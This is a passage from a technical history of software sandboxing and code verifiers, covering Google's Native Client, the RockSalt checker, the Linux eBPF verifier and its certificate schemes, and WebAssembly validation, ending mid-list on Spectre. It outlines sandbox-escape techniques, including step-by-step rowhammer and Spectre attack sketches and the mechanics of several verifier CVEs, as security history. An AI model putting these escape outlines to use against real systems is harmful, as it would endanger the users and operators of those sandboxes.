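In 2009 Google invited the public to attack Native Client for cash prizes. Edward Felten, one of the researchers who had broken Java's sandbox in 1996, chaired the judges, who also included Morrisett. According to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009), more than 600 people took part. The winners, Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes, reported 12 valid flaws, including holes in the validator and several ways to make the system treat one type of data as another. The runners-up found memory errors, such as a program freeing the same object twice. Google's *Security Contest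 Archive* lists 20 issues from the five winning teams.

The runners-up found flaws involving C++ features. The validator was written in C, so the flaws were probably in the trusted code around it. As with Java, an attacker could ignore the checker and look for mistakes in the software that provided services to the confined program.

Google concluded that the contest had found only implementation errors and no major flaw in the architecture. That was a fair reading of the results, though the entrants may have missed flaws. In an interview with The Register (2011), Morrisett called Native Client "pretty robust" but said that security holes in the validator were a particular worry.

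### A checker with a proof

In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues presented a replacement for Google's validator and proved it correct. They objected that Google's validator mixed decoding with policy checks, which made it hard to tell which instructions it allowed. Their checker was about 80 lines written in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq.

RockSalt compares the code with three patterns: a mask followed by a computed jump, a jump to a fixed address, and a permitted instruction that does not jump. A program written in Coq turns each pattern into a table. RockSalt looks up the code byte by byte in these tables and rejects the module if no pattern matches. At the end, it checks the fixed jumps and bundle boundaries as Google's validator does.

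The theorem states that if the checker accepts a module and the browser has set up the segments correctly, the module reads and writes only its own data and never leaves its own code. The proof shows that after every instruction, or after a mask and the jump that follows it, the segment registers and the code are unchanged and the next instruction is one that the checker matched. Unlike proof-carrying code, RockSalt needed only one proof, which covered every program the checker accepted.

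That proof took about 5,000 lines of definitions and another 10,000 lines of proofs, for a checker of 80 lines. Most of the difficulty was in modelling the processor. The researchers had to describe the effects of more than 70 instructions, many of which have several encodings, and they tested their model by comparing it with a real processor on over 10 million executed instructions. The tests missed a mistake that the researchers found when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could decode to two different instructions. They had copied one bit wrongly in a rare form of `mov`.

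RockSalt's finished x86 model still contained errors. *SaltShaker*, a tool from the University of Washington, later compared it with another formal description of the x86 and found seven bugs, which RockSalt's developers fixed. An error in the model does not necessarily make the checker unsafe, but it means that the theorem describes a processor that differs from real ones.

RockSalt took 0.24 seconds to check a program generated from about 200,000 lines of C, compared with 0.90 seconds for Google's validator. On small programs the researchers could not measure a difference. Comparing the two validators' sizes is less fair, because Google's also handled floating-point arithmetic, which many graphics and physics programs need and RockSalt did not support. The researchers also translated the checker into C by hand to fit it into Native Client, and did not prove the translation correct. They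 relied on the C code's short length, under 100 lines, and on tests in which it agreed with Google's validator on more than 2,000 small programs.

### Escaping through the memory chips

Software fault isolation depends on memory keeping its contents until a program writes to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues published evidence that many memory chips do not meet this condition. The cells in these chips are so small and close together that reading one row many times rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as rowhammer.

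Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used rowhammer to break out of the 64-bit version of Native Client. Seaborn worked on Native Client himself. On 64-bit processors, the guard masks the target address and adds the start of the sandbox to it before the jump. The exploit turned this guarded jump into an unguarded one:

1. The module fills 250 megabytes with copies of the guarded jump. The validator accepts them all.
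2. It reads pairs of addresses in this area over and over. After each read, an instruction called `CLFLUSH` removes the data from the processor's cache, so that the next read has to go to the memory chip.
3. It searches its own code for bits that have flipped. Native Client allowed modules to read their code, so this was easy.
4. One useful flip changes the jump's register from rax, which the guard has masked, to rcx, which the module controls. The module then jumps into the middle of another instruction, where it has hidden a system call.

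The exploit could use 13 percent of the possible flips in the jump sequence. If a flip was not usable, the module continued.

A proof like RockSalt's would not have prevented this. It shows that the code never changes by showing that the module never writes to it, and the module never did. The proof would have remained valid for a processor with perfect memory. Three years later, the Spectre attacks exploited speculative execution, which such models of the hardware also leave out.

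Google changed the validator to reject `CLFLUSH`. Few ordinary programs need this instruction, so the change hardly affected producers. An operating system could not do the same, because x86 processors let any program use the instruction and the kernel cannot turn it off. However, Seaborn and Dullien warned that an attacker might be able to hammer memory without `CLFLUSH`, for example with ordinary reads in the right pattern. The ban removed the easiest method, but it was still unsafe to assume that memory is reliable.

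### The portable version and the withdrawal

A Native Client module ran only on the type of processor its producer had compiled it for. Google did not want web pages to depend on particular processors, so in Chrome it limited these modules mainly to programs from its Web Store. Google introduced Portable Native Client, or PNaCl, for the open web in 2013. The producer compiled a program to a portable format based on the internal language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Chrome then translated the program to machine code on the user's computer, and the validator checked the result.

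The translator, like any other compiler, was therefore outside the trusted computing base for confinement. It still added some protection because a PNaCl program could not contain `CLFLUSH`, so an attacker using the rowhammer exploit would first have had to find a bug that made the translator produce that instruction.

No other major browser adopted PNaCl, as HTML Goodies' *Google Officially Ends Support for PNaCl* (2017) noted. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, developed an alternative called asm.js, a subset of JavaScript that compilers could produce from C and browsers could run quickly. Because asm.js programs were valid JavaScript, they worked in every browser from the start, though more slowly in some.

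In May 2017 Google announced that it would remove PNaCl from Chrome in early 2018, except in Chrome's own apps and extensions. Nelson (2017) explained in *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* that Google was removing PNaCl because it had never worked seamlessly across browsers and few people used it. Google would put its effort into WebAssembly, a portable code format that all the major browser makers had agreed to support.

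Neither reason concerned the validator or the speed of the guards. The contest and the rowhammer exploit had led only to repairs, and the overhead was low. Tying modules to one type of processor was a technical weakness, but PNaCl had removed it.

The larger obstacles were political. Google controlled the design, and PNaCl's portable format came from a compiler project that had not intended it as a permanent standard. Modules also reached the browser through Pepper, a large set of functions for graphics, sound, input and other services, much of which duplicated what browsers already offered to JavaScript. Other browser makers would have had to build and secure this second interface, then follow Google's changes to it, and Mozilla declined. Such refusals partly caused the low usage, since developers who chose PNaCl still needed another version of their program for everyone who did not use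 Chrome.

WebAssembly programs use the browser's existing interfaces, which avoided the dispute over Pepper. However, browsers have to trust the compiler they use to run WebAssembly, whereas Native Client's validator checked the machine code itself. Chrome already trusted a compiler for JavaScript, so Google gave up less security than it would have with a system built from scratch.

### Fault isolation after Native Client

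Native Client's method is still in use, although the product has been discontinued. Researchers have used Native Client to confine the machine-code libraries that Java and Android programs call, and to run customers' code on shared servers. On a server, one company usually controls both the compiler and the host interface, so it does not need its competitors to agree on a standard.

Lightweight Fault Isolation, which Zachary Yedidia of Stanford University presented in 2024, brings the technique to 64-bit ARM processors. Their instructions are all four bytes long, so the code needs no bundles or padding. Each sandbox occupies 4 gigabytes, and many loads and stores can add a 32-bit offset to its starting address, so they often need no separate guard instruction. With loads, stores and jumps all guarded, standard test programs ran about 7 percent slower on average, compared with about 20 percent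 for the same protection in Wahbe and colleagues' 1993 work. Tens of thousands of these sandboxes fit into one process. A small verifier still checks the machine code, whichever compiler produced it.

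## The Linux eBPF verifier, 2014 to 2026

Linux runs extensions inside its kernel with few of the guards that Native Client relied on. A verifier in the kernel analyzes each program to establish that it is safe, so the producer does not have to supply a proof.

eBPF is a bytecode for a virtual processor with eleven 64-bit registers and a small stack. Linux 3.18 introduced it in December 2014. A process passes an eBPF program to the kernel, the verifier checks it, and a compiler in the kernel usually translates it into machine code. eBPF programs filter packets, trace system activity and enforce security rules. They use the rest of the kernel through helper functions, which are their host interface.

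### Following the paths

According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates the program from the first instruction and follows each path through it. Like Java's verifier, it records a type for each register, such as "number", "pointer into the packet" or "pointer to the stack". It also records which numbers the register might hold.

The verifier tracks the possible values of each register in two ways. The first is a range between a smallest and a largest value. The verifier keeps four ranges per register, because the same bits can represent a signed or an unsigned number, and a program can use all 64 bits or only the lower 32. The second is a list of known bits. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) uses x for an unknown bit, so 01x0 means 4 or 6. If the range for the same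 register is 2 to 6, the verifier can combine the two facts and narrow the range to 4 to 6.

One example is Necula and Lee's port filter, which has to calculate where the port number is in the packet. In the simplified eBPF version below, r3 points to the start of the packet and r4 to its end. The program has already checked that the packet is at least 15 bytes long.

| Instruction | What the verifier records |
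|---|---|
| `r6 = byte at r3 + 14` | r6 is 0 to 255, bits xxxxxxxx |
| `r6 &= 15` | r6 is 0 to 15, bits 0000xxxx |
| `r6 *= 4` | r6 is 0 to 60, bits 00xxxx00 |
| `r3 += r6` | r3 points 0 to 60 bytes into the packet, with no bytes known to be readable |
| `r7 = r3 + 18` | r7 points 18 bytes beyond r3 |
| `if r7 > r4 goto end` | if the program continues, 18 bytes starting at r3 are readable |
| `r0 = two bytes at r3 + 16` | bytes 16 and 17 are among the 18, so the read is safe |

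Without the comparison with r4, the verifier records no readable bytes for r3 and rejects the program. If r6 could exceed 65,535, the verifier would ignore the comparison, because adding a large number to an address might make it wrap around to a small one. The known bits of r6 end in two zeros, so r6 is a multiple of 4, a fact the verifier uses on processors that require aligned addresses.

At a branch, the verifier usually has to follow both paths. To limit the work, it uses pruning, which skips the rest of a path if the verifier has already approved the same instruction for a more general state. For example, if the remaining code is safe when r6 is anywhere from 0 to 60, it is also safe when r6 is 0 to 15. Linux at first rejected all loops but now accepts some. The verifier typically simulates these one iteration at a time, so the producer does not have to supply an invariant. It rejects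 a program if checking it requires processing more than a million instructions.

### Safe programs that fail

The verifier mostly records facts about one register at a time, without recording how registers are related. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two lists of function calls into an 800-byte buffer. The first write returns its length *n*, between 0 and 800. The second write starts at byte *n* and may use only the remaining 800 − *n* bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier records the second write's starting point and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

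In another case, a program from a monitoring tool copied a number from one register to another, checked that the copy was at most 499, and later used the original to index a 501-byte table. The copying involved two shifts, after which the verifier no longer linked the copy to the original, so it calculated that the index could be as high as 511, past the end of the table. The programmer could test the original register as well, but an optimizing compiler may delete the second test as redundant.

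When the verifier rejects correct code, programmers rearrange it until it passes. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where the verifier stopped, but the fact needed to prove the program safe may have been lost much earlier. Alden (2025), in *In search of a stable BPF verifier*, reports that new kernels sometimes break programs that used to pass. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an outage in which the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

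Accepting more programs has made the verifier larger. It had about 2,000 lines in 2014. By Linux 6.11 in 2024, it had more than 22,000, according to *SoK: Challenges and Paths Toward Memory Safety for eBPF*, by Huang, Sampson and colleagues. Support for one kind of loop took 595 lines in 2023. All of this code is in the trusted computing base, and it runs in the kernel on input that an attacker may have written.

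### What the verifier got wrong

Mistakes are worst when they leave a possible value out of the verifier's records, because every later check relies on those records. Manfred Paul, a security researcher, reported two well-known cases.

In CVE-2020-8835, the verifier had established that a 64-bit register held a value between 1 and 2³² + 1, and had to compute the possible values of its lower 32 bits. It took the lower 32 bits of each limit, which equal 1 in both cases, and recorded that the register's lower half was always 1. But the range also includes values such as 2, whose lower half is not 1.

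CVE-2021-3490 involved bitwise operations such as AND. If the lower 32 bits of two registers hold 1 and 2, their AND is 0. The verifier updated the known bits correctly but kept the old range, whose minimum and maximum were both 1. When it combined the two, it got a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 0. The function for the lower 32 bits relied on the 64-bit function to update the range, but that function did so only if all 64 bits were known. The flaw could let an ordinary user take over the machine.

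Pruning has also had bugs. In CVE-2023-2163, the verifier failed to track that one register's value depended on another's, so it treated an unsafe path as equivalent to one it had already approved and skipped checking it.

Huang and colleagues counted 325 memory errors that syzbot, an automated testing service, had reported in the eBPF subsystem since 2016, more than half of them since 2023. Every program that triggered one of these errors had passed the verifier. The count overstates the number of verifier bugs, since a correctly checked program can also trigger a bug in a helper function. But helpers often rely on the verifier to check their arguments, so one verifier bug can make many of them unsafe.

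### Closing eBPF to ordinary users

From 2016, Linux let any user load a few types of eBPF program. Many distributions have since turned this off. Ubuntu's notice of the change, which Jia and colleagues cite, covered releases as old as 16.04. The reasons included verifier bugs and Spectre, which can leak data even through a program that passes every check. The kernel developers mentioned such attacks when they made the restriction Linux's default in 2021.

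An attacker on such a system needs special rights to submit a program to the verifier. For most users, the verifier now mainly protects the kernel from mistakes in software that an administrator chose to install. This is a much weaker role than Necula and Lee intended, and the change suggests that distributors did not want the verifier to be their only defence against hostile users.

Hostile programs can still reach the verifier. Administrators often give software in containers the CAP_BPF right, which lets it load eBPF programs without full control of the machine. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a four-year-old kernel flaw that let a holder of CAP_BPF gain full control. CAP_BPF is also very broad. *KRAKENGUARD*, a 2026 proposal for finer permissions, points out that a malicious process can use it to trace sensitive activity, which the verifier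 was never meant to prevent.

### Checking the checker

Researchers at Rutgers University built a tool called Agni to prove that the verifier's range calculations are sound. Agni translates the kernel's C code for each operation into a logical formula. A solver then looks for a counterexample, meaning values that fit the verifier's records before the operation but produce a result that the records afterwards rule out. For example, if a register holds a value between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new records must allow every value from 12 to 16.

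*Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports that Agni checked 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and found 27 previously unknown bugs. Some operations were wrong when checked alone, but *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a shared step narrowed their inputs first, which prevented the errors. With that step included, recent versions were sound. Kernel developers now run Agni in their routine tests, and its proofs extend to version 7.1-rc1.

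The proofs cover only part of the verifier and establish only what their specification requires. Sun and Su found errors even in the range analysis that Agni had verified. The specification also placed no useful requirements on how the verifier handles branches that can never run. Suppose a register's range is 0 to 15, but its known bits show that it is exactly 15. When a program tested whether the value was at most 10, an older verifier checked only the range and followed the impossible branch. It cut the range to 0 to 10, then raised the minimum to 15 to match the known bits, which produced a range from 15 to 10. It eventually discarded its information about the register and continued as if any value were possible. No unsafe program got through, but the verifier could reject a safe one because of code that would never run. Kernel developers patched cases of this problem for more than three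 years. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised a quick test for such contradictions, and Linux has adopted its central operation.

Sun and Su's own method, state embedding, needs no specification. It turns the verifier against itself:

1. Run a program that the verifier has accepted, and note the actual value of a register, for example −1.
2. Add an instruction to the program that performs a forbidden operation if the register equals −1.
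3. Give the new program to the verifier, which should reject it, because −1 is a possible value.

If the verifier accepts the new program, its records must have omitted a value that actually occurred. One program stored −1 on the stack as a 64-bit number, which sets all 64 bits. A wrong conversion in the verifier's C code made it record 4,294,967,295 instead, with the upper 32 bits zero. The verifier therefore treated a later test for negative numbers as certain to fail and never checked the forbidden operation.

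In one month the method found 15 logic bugs, two of them exploitable. *Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier with Structured and Sanitized Program* (2024) describes another tester, which monitors accepted programs for run-time errors and found six serious bugs in the verifier. Without such methods, testers would miss wrongly accepted programs, which cause no visible failure. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025), proposed building a similar check into the kernel.

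PREVAIL, which Elazar Gershuni and colleagues published in 2019, is a separate verifier that works differently from the one in Linux. It records relations between registers, merges paths where they meet, and calculates a fixed point for loops, much as Java's verifier does for types. Microsoft uses it in eBPF for Windows, where it runs in a protected process outside the kernel. A comparison presented at FOSDEM, a developers' conference, in 2025 rated PREVAIL as sound by design but noted that few researchers had studied it. The Linux verifier's list of known bugs is therefore longer partly because researchers have examined it more closely.

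A further proposal, *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, brings back run-time guards. It rewrites each program to stop if a register's actual value is not one the verifier recorded as possible. An error in the verifier's records then ends the program instead of exposing the kernel.

### Proofs on demand

Sun and Su also worked on the opposite problem, the rejection of safe programs. In "Prove It to the Kernel", which won an award at the SOSP conference in October 2025, they returned to the idea of proof-carrying code, but used proofs only where the verifier gets stuck. Their system is called BCF, for eBPF Certificate Framework. Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, explained it to the kernel developers:

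1. When a check fails, the verifier traces back to the instructions that affected the register in question.
2. It goes through these instructions again and writes down an exact formula for each value instead of a range.
3. It produces a condition stating that the program takes this path and the check fails. If the condition can never be true, the program is safe at this point.
4. An ordinary process outside the kernel gives the condition to cvc5, a solver for formulas about numbers and bits, which looks for a proof that it is impossible.
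5. The kernel checks the proof and continues with the corrected range.

For the 800-byte buffer, the condition is that 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 800 and *n* + (800 − *n*) > 800. The proof cancels *n* and −*n*, which leaves 800 > 800, a contradiction. It takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, most of which deal with conversions between 32 and 64 bits.

Reasoning about individual bits requires longer proofs. In one of Sun's examples, a register can only hold 0 or −134, but the verifier follows a branch where it would have to hold −136. The proof that this branch is impossible has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

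As in Necula and Lee's system, the kernel computes the condition itself, so a producer cannot substitute an easier one. Users have to trust the added code that constructs the condition and a proof checker of about 5,000 lines, but not the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Previously rejected programs that BCF could verify | 403 of 512 (79%) |
| Size of the proofs | 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes |
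| Time to check the largest proofs | under about 3 seconds |

Most proofs are far below the upper limits. In Cai and colleagues' later measurements, 98.6 percent of the proofs took about 12 or 13 microseconds to check.

The acceptance rate may not carry over to other programs. Sun and Su compiled the same source code with different compilers and settings to get object files that the verifier rejected. They collected 1,588 files and removed near-duplicates, which left the 512. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF in Linux, replied that many of the failures looked alike and asked which gaps in the verifier they revealed. If there were only a few, developers might be able to fix them directly. Sun answered with more examples that he thought small improvements could not handle, but he had only roughly sorted the failures.

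BCF had apparently not become part of Linux by November 2026. Cai and colleagues still had to add its patches to the kernel for their experiments.

### Forged certificates

Cai and colleagues set out to describe BCF's proof checker formally and found 13 bugs in it. For one kind of proof step, the checker accepted the producer's conclusion without checking it. Honest proofs also use this kind of step, which made up 7.2 percent of the steps in BCF's test files.

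Another bug was a rule that multiplying two numbers by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. This is true of ordinary integers, but not of machine integers, which have a limited size. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is greater than 0. Necula's textbook chapter had made the same simplification, and SpecialJ also had a false rule that a hostile producer could exploit.

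Because a single false fact is enough to prove anything, Cai and colleagues could build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted as a refutation of any condition. A kernel with BCF also accepted their forged certificates. BCF was meant to make the verifier more precise without making the kernel less secure, but these bugs gave attackers a new way around the verifier.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that it accepts a certificate only if the condition is impossible, that its C code has no memory errors, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. The limit on running time prevents an attacker from tying up the kernel with a certificate that takes extremely long to check. The proof that the C code matches the specification is 52,398 lines long. Cai and colleagues developed the proofs with the AI tools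 Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, and relied on Lean to check them.

Keel accepted 1,226 of the 1,588 object files, the same ones BCF's checker accepted, and was 1.3 times faster overall. Keel's correctness theorem does not cover the part of the verifier that constructs the condition. If that part wrote down the wrong formula, Keel would correctly check a proof that did not show the program was safe.

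### Replacing the search entirely

Other researchers want to replace more of the verifier's analysis with certificate checking. In *VEP* (2025), programmers annotate their C code, a tool verifies it outside the kernel, and a small bytecode checker validates the resulting proof. An earlier project, Exoverifier, used general proofs in Lean, but Cai and colleagues report that the proofs became very large and that the developers gave up.

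*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposed a certificate that contains loop invariants and the relations between registers, much like the certificates of 1997. His group's prototype handles only a subset of eBPF. Early tests suggest that it does best on large programs, where the current verifier has to explore many paths.

Fink considers the safety policy a central problem. It must state what every instruction and helper function may do, and both the proof generator and the checker must follow it. The kernel's developers can choose their own certificate format without negotiating with competitors, but they have never written the policy down separately from the verifier's code, which they change with every release.

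## WebAssembly: validation designed into the language, 2015 to 2026

Unlike eBPF, WebAssembly (Wasm) has written rules for valid code, and its designers shaped the language so that a short program could check whether code follows them. Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple announced this portable bytecode in 2015, and all four companies' browsers could run it by the end of 2017. A compiler turns a program written in a language such as C, C++ or Rust into a WebAssembly module. The browser then validates the module and translates it into machine code.

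### A language made for checking

WebAssembly has no instruction that jumps to an arbitrary address. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg et al., 2017) describes code made of nested blocks, loops and conditionals. A branch can target only the constructs that enclose it, which are numbered outwards from 0. A branch to a block jumps to the block's end, and a branch to a loop jumps back to the loop's start. A module therefore cannot jump into the middle of an instruction, which Native Client needed bundles and masks to prevent.

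WebAssembly instructions take their operands from a stack, as in Java bytecode. The original version had only four types of value, which were integers and floating-point numbers in 32-bit and 64-bit sizes. Every block declares the types of the values it takes from the stack and of those it leaves there. A module cannot access return addresses.

A module keeps most of its data in linear memory, an array of bytes whose addresses start at 0. The array is separate from the code, the call stack and the browser's own data. If a module loads *w* bytes from address *k* with a fixed offset *o*, the access must satisfy

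*k* + *o* + *w* ≤ size of the memory

Otherwise the module traps, meaning it stops with an error. The sum does not wrap around, so a module cannot pass the test by using a huge address. On 64-bit processors the browser can usually omit the test. Instead, it reserves 8 gigabytes of address space for each memory and makes everything beyond the memory's current size inaccessible. Since *k* and *o* are both below 2³², the access starts within the reserved space, and the hardware stops it if it touches the inaccessible part.

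A module cannot open a file or send a message by itself. To do either, it must call a function that it lists as an import and that the host supplies when starting the module. These imports are its host interface, and a module without any can only compute.

The policy is much weaker than Java's. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overrun its own arrays, because the engine (the software that runs the module) protects the memory as a whole but not the individual objects in it.

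### Two stacks and a single pass

W3C's *Validation Algorithm* (2021) describes a validator with two stacks. The operand stack holds the types of the values that the program's stack would contain. The control stack has one frame for each construct the validator has entered but not yet left. Each frame records the construct's declared types and the height of the operand stack when the validator entered the construct.

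The function below, in simplified notation, adds up the whole numbers from *n* down to 1. It takes an integer `n`, has a local variable `total` that starts at 0, and returns an integer.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Operand stack afterwards | Control stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `loop` | marks the start of the loop | empty | function, loop |
| `local.get total` | pushes the total | `i32` | function, loop |
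| `local.get n` | pushes n | `i32`, `i32` | function, loop |
| `i32.add` | adds them | `i32` | function, loop |
| `local.set total` | stores the new total | empty | function, loop |
| `local.get n` | pushes n | `i32` | function, loop |
| `i32.const 1` | pushes 1 | `i32`, `i32` | function, loop |
| `i32.sub` | subtracts 1 from n | `i32` | function, loop |
| `local.tee n` | stores the result and keeps a copy | `i32` | function, loop |
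| `br_if 0` | repeats the loop unless the copy is zero | empty | function, loop |
| `end` | ends the loop | empty | function |
| `local.get total` | pushes the total | `i32` | function |
| `end` | returns the total | empty | empty |

At `br_if 0`, the validator removes the integer condition from the stack and looks up the innermost frame. This loop takes no parameters, so the branch is valid. At each `end`, the validator removes the declared results and checks that the stack is back to the height recorded in the frame.

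If an attacker inserted `i32.const 7` before the loop and deleted the first `local.get total`, the addition would use the 7 on the first iteration. On each later iteration, it would take a value from deeper in the stack that does not belong to the loop. The validator rejects this code at `i32.add`. The loop's frame records a stack height of 1, for the 7. The addition removes one integer, which brings the stack down to that height, and then needs another, which the loop may not take from below it.

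A WebAssembly loop declares its types at the start, so the validator needs only one pass, whereas Java's original verifier has to re-examine a loop until its types stop changing.

The validator must also reject a branch whose target would lie beyond the outermost frame. The published pseudo-code has a small error here: it rejects the branch only if the number of frames is less than the branch's number. With two frames, it would therefore accept `br 2` and then try to access a nonexistent third frame. The formal rule, which defines what is valid, requires the target to exist.

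Code after an unconditional branch never runs, but the validator still checks it. The stack's contents at that point are unknown, so an instruction can take operands of unknown type. For example, an integer addition is valid there even if the code has pushed only one integer, but not if it has just pushed a floating-point number. This lets a compiler leave dead code in place without tracking what the stack would have held.

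Haas and colleagues measured WebAssembly validation at 75 to 150 megabytes per second on one processor thread, about as fast as a gigabit network delivers code. WebAssembly's typing rules fit on one page, while the Java specification took more than 150 pages to describe bytecode verification.

### A standard with a machine-checked proof

The 2017 paper also defined exactly what each instruction does, as a set of rules for rewriting one state of the program into the next. It stated two properties of valid programs:

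- **Preservation.** If a program of some type takes a step, the result has the same type.
- **Progress.** A valid program has either finished with values, trapped, or can take another step.

Together they imply that a valid program never gets stuck, much as in Necula and Lee's theorem. WebAssembly needs only one such proof for the whole language, so module authors do not have to supply their own.

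Conrad Watt, then at Cambridge, reported in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018) that no proof of these properties was available before his own. He wrote the rules in Isabelle in about 700 lines and needed roughly 11,000 for the whole project. While trying to prove progress, he found that a trap inside nested blocks could get stuck instead of ending the program. The rules also accepted a `return` outside any function. In addition, the draft listed conditions for functions imported from the host, but a function could meet them all and still crash a valid program. The standard's editors corrected all three errors and entirely rewrote the section on host functions. Watt also proved that a single-pass type checker accepts exactly the programs that the rules allow.

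Keeping such proofs up to date was harder. Anyone adding a feature had to write every rule twice, in formal notation and in English, and researchers then translated the rules by hand for their proof assistants. In March 2025 the group that develops WebAssembly voted to adopt SpecTec, a language for writing each rule once. Rossberg explains in *SpecTec has been adopted* (2025) that the tool generates the formal notation, the English text and definitions for the Rocq proof assistant from the same source. It can also run the rules as an interpreter, which passes all applicable official tests. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) reports that SpecTec exposed ten errors in five proposals that were ready for the next version.

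Version 3.0, from September 2025, was the first edition produced this way. Its additions include 64-bit memories, exceptions and objects that the browser's garbage collector manages (Rossberg, 2025). Most major browsers already run 3.0, but Imperial College London, whose researchers build the Rocq part of SpecTec, lists soundness proofs only for versions 1.0 and 2.0.

The validator has grown too. Haas and colleagues called the original type system "embarrassingly simple". WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm*, written for the new objects, adds a hierarchy of types and a third stack that records which local variables the code has initialized. Validation still takes one pass, but engine developers have more rules to implement and more chances to make a mistake.

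### Mistakes in the engine

At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2024, Manfred Paul, who had also found two of the eBPF verifier's flaws, exploited a mistake in V8, the engine in Chrome. The mistake was in V8's implementation of WebAssembly, not in the language's definition. V8 allowed a module to define up to a million types and used the numbers above that limit for built-in types. It did not always enforce the limit when a module declared types in groups, so a module could define a type with the same number as a built-in one, and V8 would confuse the two. Paul used this flaw, CVE-2024-2887, to run code of his choice in the process that displays web pages, in both Chrome and Microsoft's Edge.

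Even if the validator is correct, the compiler that turns the valid module into machine code can still have bugs. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) gives figures for attacks on V8 bugs, including those in its JavaScript code. Every Chrome exploit caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began by corrupting memory in the process that displays pages, and 60 percent of those flaws were in V8. Roughly half of the V8 flaws that attackers have used over the years were in its compilers.

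Wasmtime, an engine that companies use mainly on servers, had a serious compiler bug in 2023. An x86 processor can multiply an index by 8 and add it to an address in one instruction. Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, used this feature when a module's own code multiplied an index by 8 to compute an address. In WebAssembly, the product of two 32-bit integers wraps around at 2³², but the processor calculated it with 64 bits. An index of 2³¹ should have given a product of 0, but the machine code accessed an address 16 gigabytes past the start of the module's memory, beyond the space reserved for it. A valid module could therefore read and write the host's memory.

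The same kind of error returned in 2026. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) announced 12 flaws, 11 of which the developers had found with AI tools. That was three times as many advisories as in all of 2025. Two of the flaws were critical sandbox escapes. One was in Cranelift's code for 64-bit ARM processors, which again failed to wrap an address around and accessed memory much further away. The other was in Winch, a newer compiler that users have to select themselves.

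Neither flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, historically the version most used in production. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* advisory, the ARM flaw required 64-bit memories, and Wasmtime's default Spectre protection blocked it. The two flaws therefore threatened fewer systems than the word "critical" suggests. Still, six of the 11 flaws were in the compilers, on which the developers had spent thousands of hours.

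Researchers had formally verified the rules by which Cranelift chooses machine instructions, including those for ARM. But nobody had updated their model after a change in version 32 introduced the bug, so the proof was valid only for an earlier version of the compiler. When the developers updated the model, the verification tool flagged the bug. They now plan to run the tool on every change to these rules.

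### Checking the compiler's output

Native Client avoided trusting its compiler by validating the machine code. Johnson, Thien and colleagues did the same for WebAssembly in their 2021 paper *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"). Their tool, VeriWasm, checked the output of Lucet, a compiler that the cloud company Fastly used to run many customers' programs in one process. An optimization in Lucet had once moved code in a way that let malicious modules read arbitrary memory.

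VeriWasm checks that a program accesses linear memory, the stack and global variables only within their limits, and that every jump, call and return goes to a permitted place. For linear memory, it records which registers hold the start of the memory and which hold a number below 2³². Lucet passes the start of the memory to each function in register rdi. A typical read looks like this:

```
mov  eax, eax                 clears the upper half of rax
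mov  rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]  reads from linear memory
```

The first instruction sets the upper 32 bits of rax to zero on this processor, although it seems to do nothing. VeriWasm then records that rax is below 2³² and accepts the read, because the address is less than 8 gigabytes from the start. If an optimization wrongly removed the first instruction, VeriWasm would have no bound on rax and would reject the program.

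Johnson and colleagues proved the method sound in Coq and tested it on two libraries in Firefox and 103 programs from Fastly's customers without a false alarm. The check was slow. UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020) reports that it processed about ten functions a second and took a median of six and a half minutes for a Fastly program. Native Client's validator was far faster because Native Client's compiler had to keep each guard next to the jump or access it protected. WebAssembly compilers move guards around and delete redundant ones, so VeriWasm has to follow values through a whole function. Several minutes may be acceptable for a program that a company installs once and runs for months, but not for a web page.

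VeriWasm also depended on Lucet's conventions, such as its use of the rdi register, and the Bytecode Alliance later retired Lucet in favour of Wasmtime. The latest release on Lib.rs' *VeriWasm* (2021) page dates from October 2021. Even when such a tool works, users must still trust the functions that the host supplies. In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues addressed this problem with a runtime whose security they could verify.

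### Spectre

Haas and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a browser could safely run untrusted modules in the same address space as other code. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, which undermined that claim.

Modern processors guess which way a branch will go and start executing the code there before they know. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, but the data they fetched stays in the cache. An attack on a memory with explicit bounds checks could work as follows:

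1. The module reads valid addresses many times, so that the processor learns to expect the bounds check to succeed.
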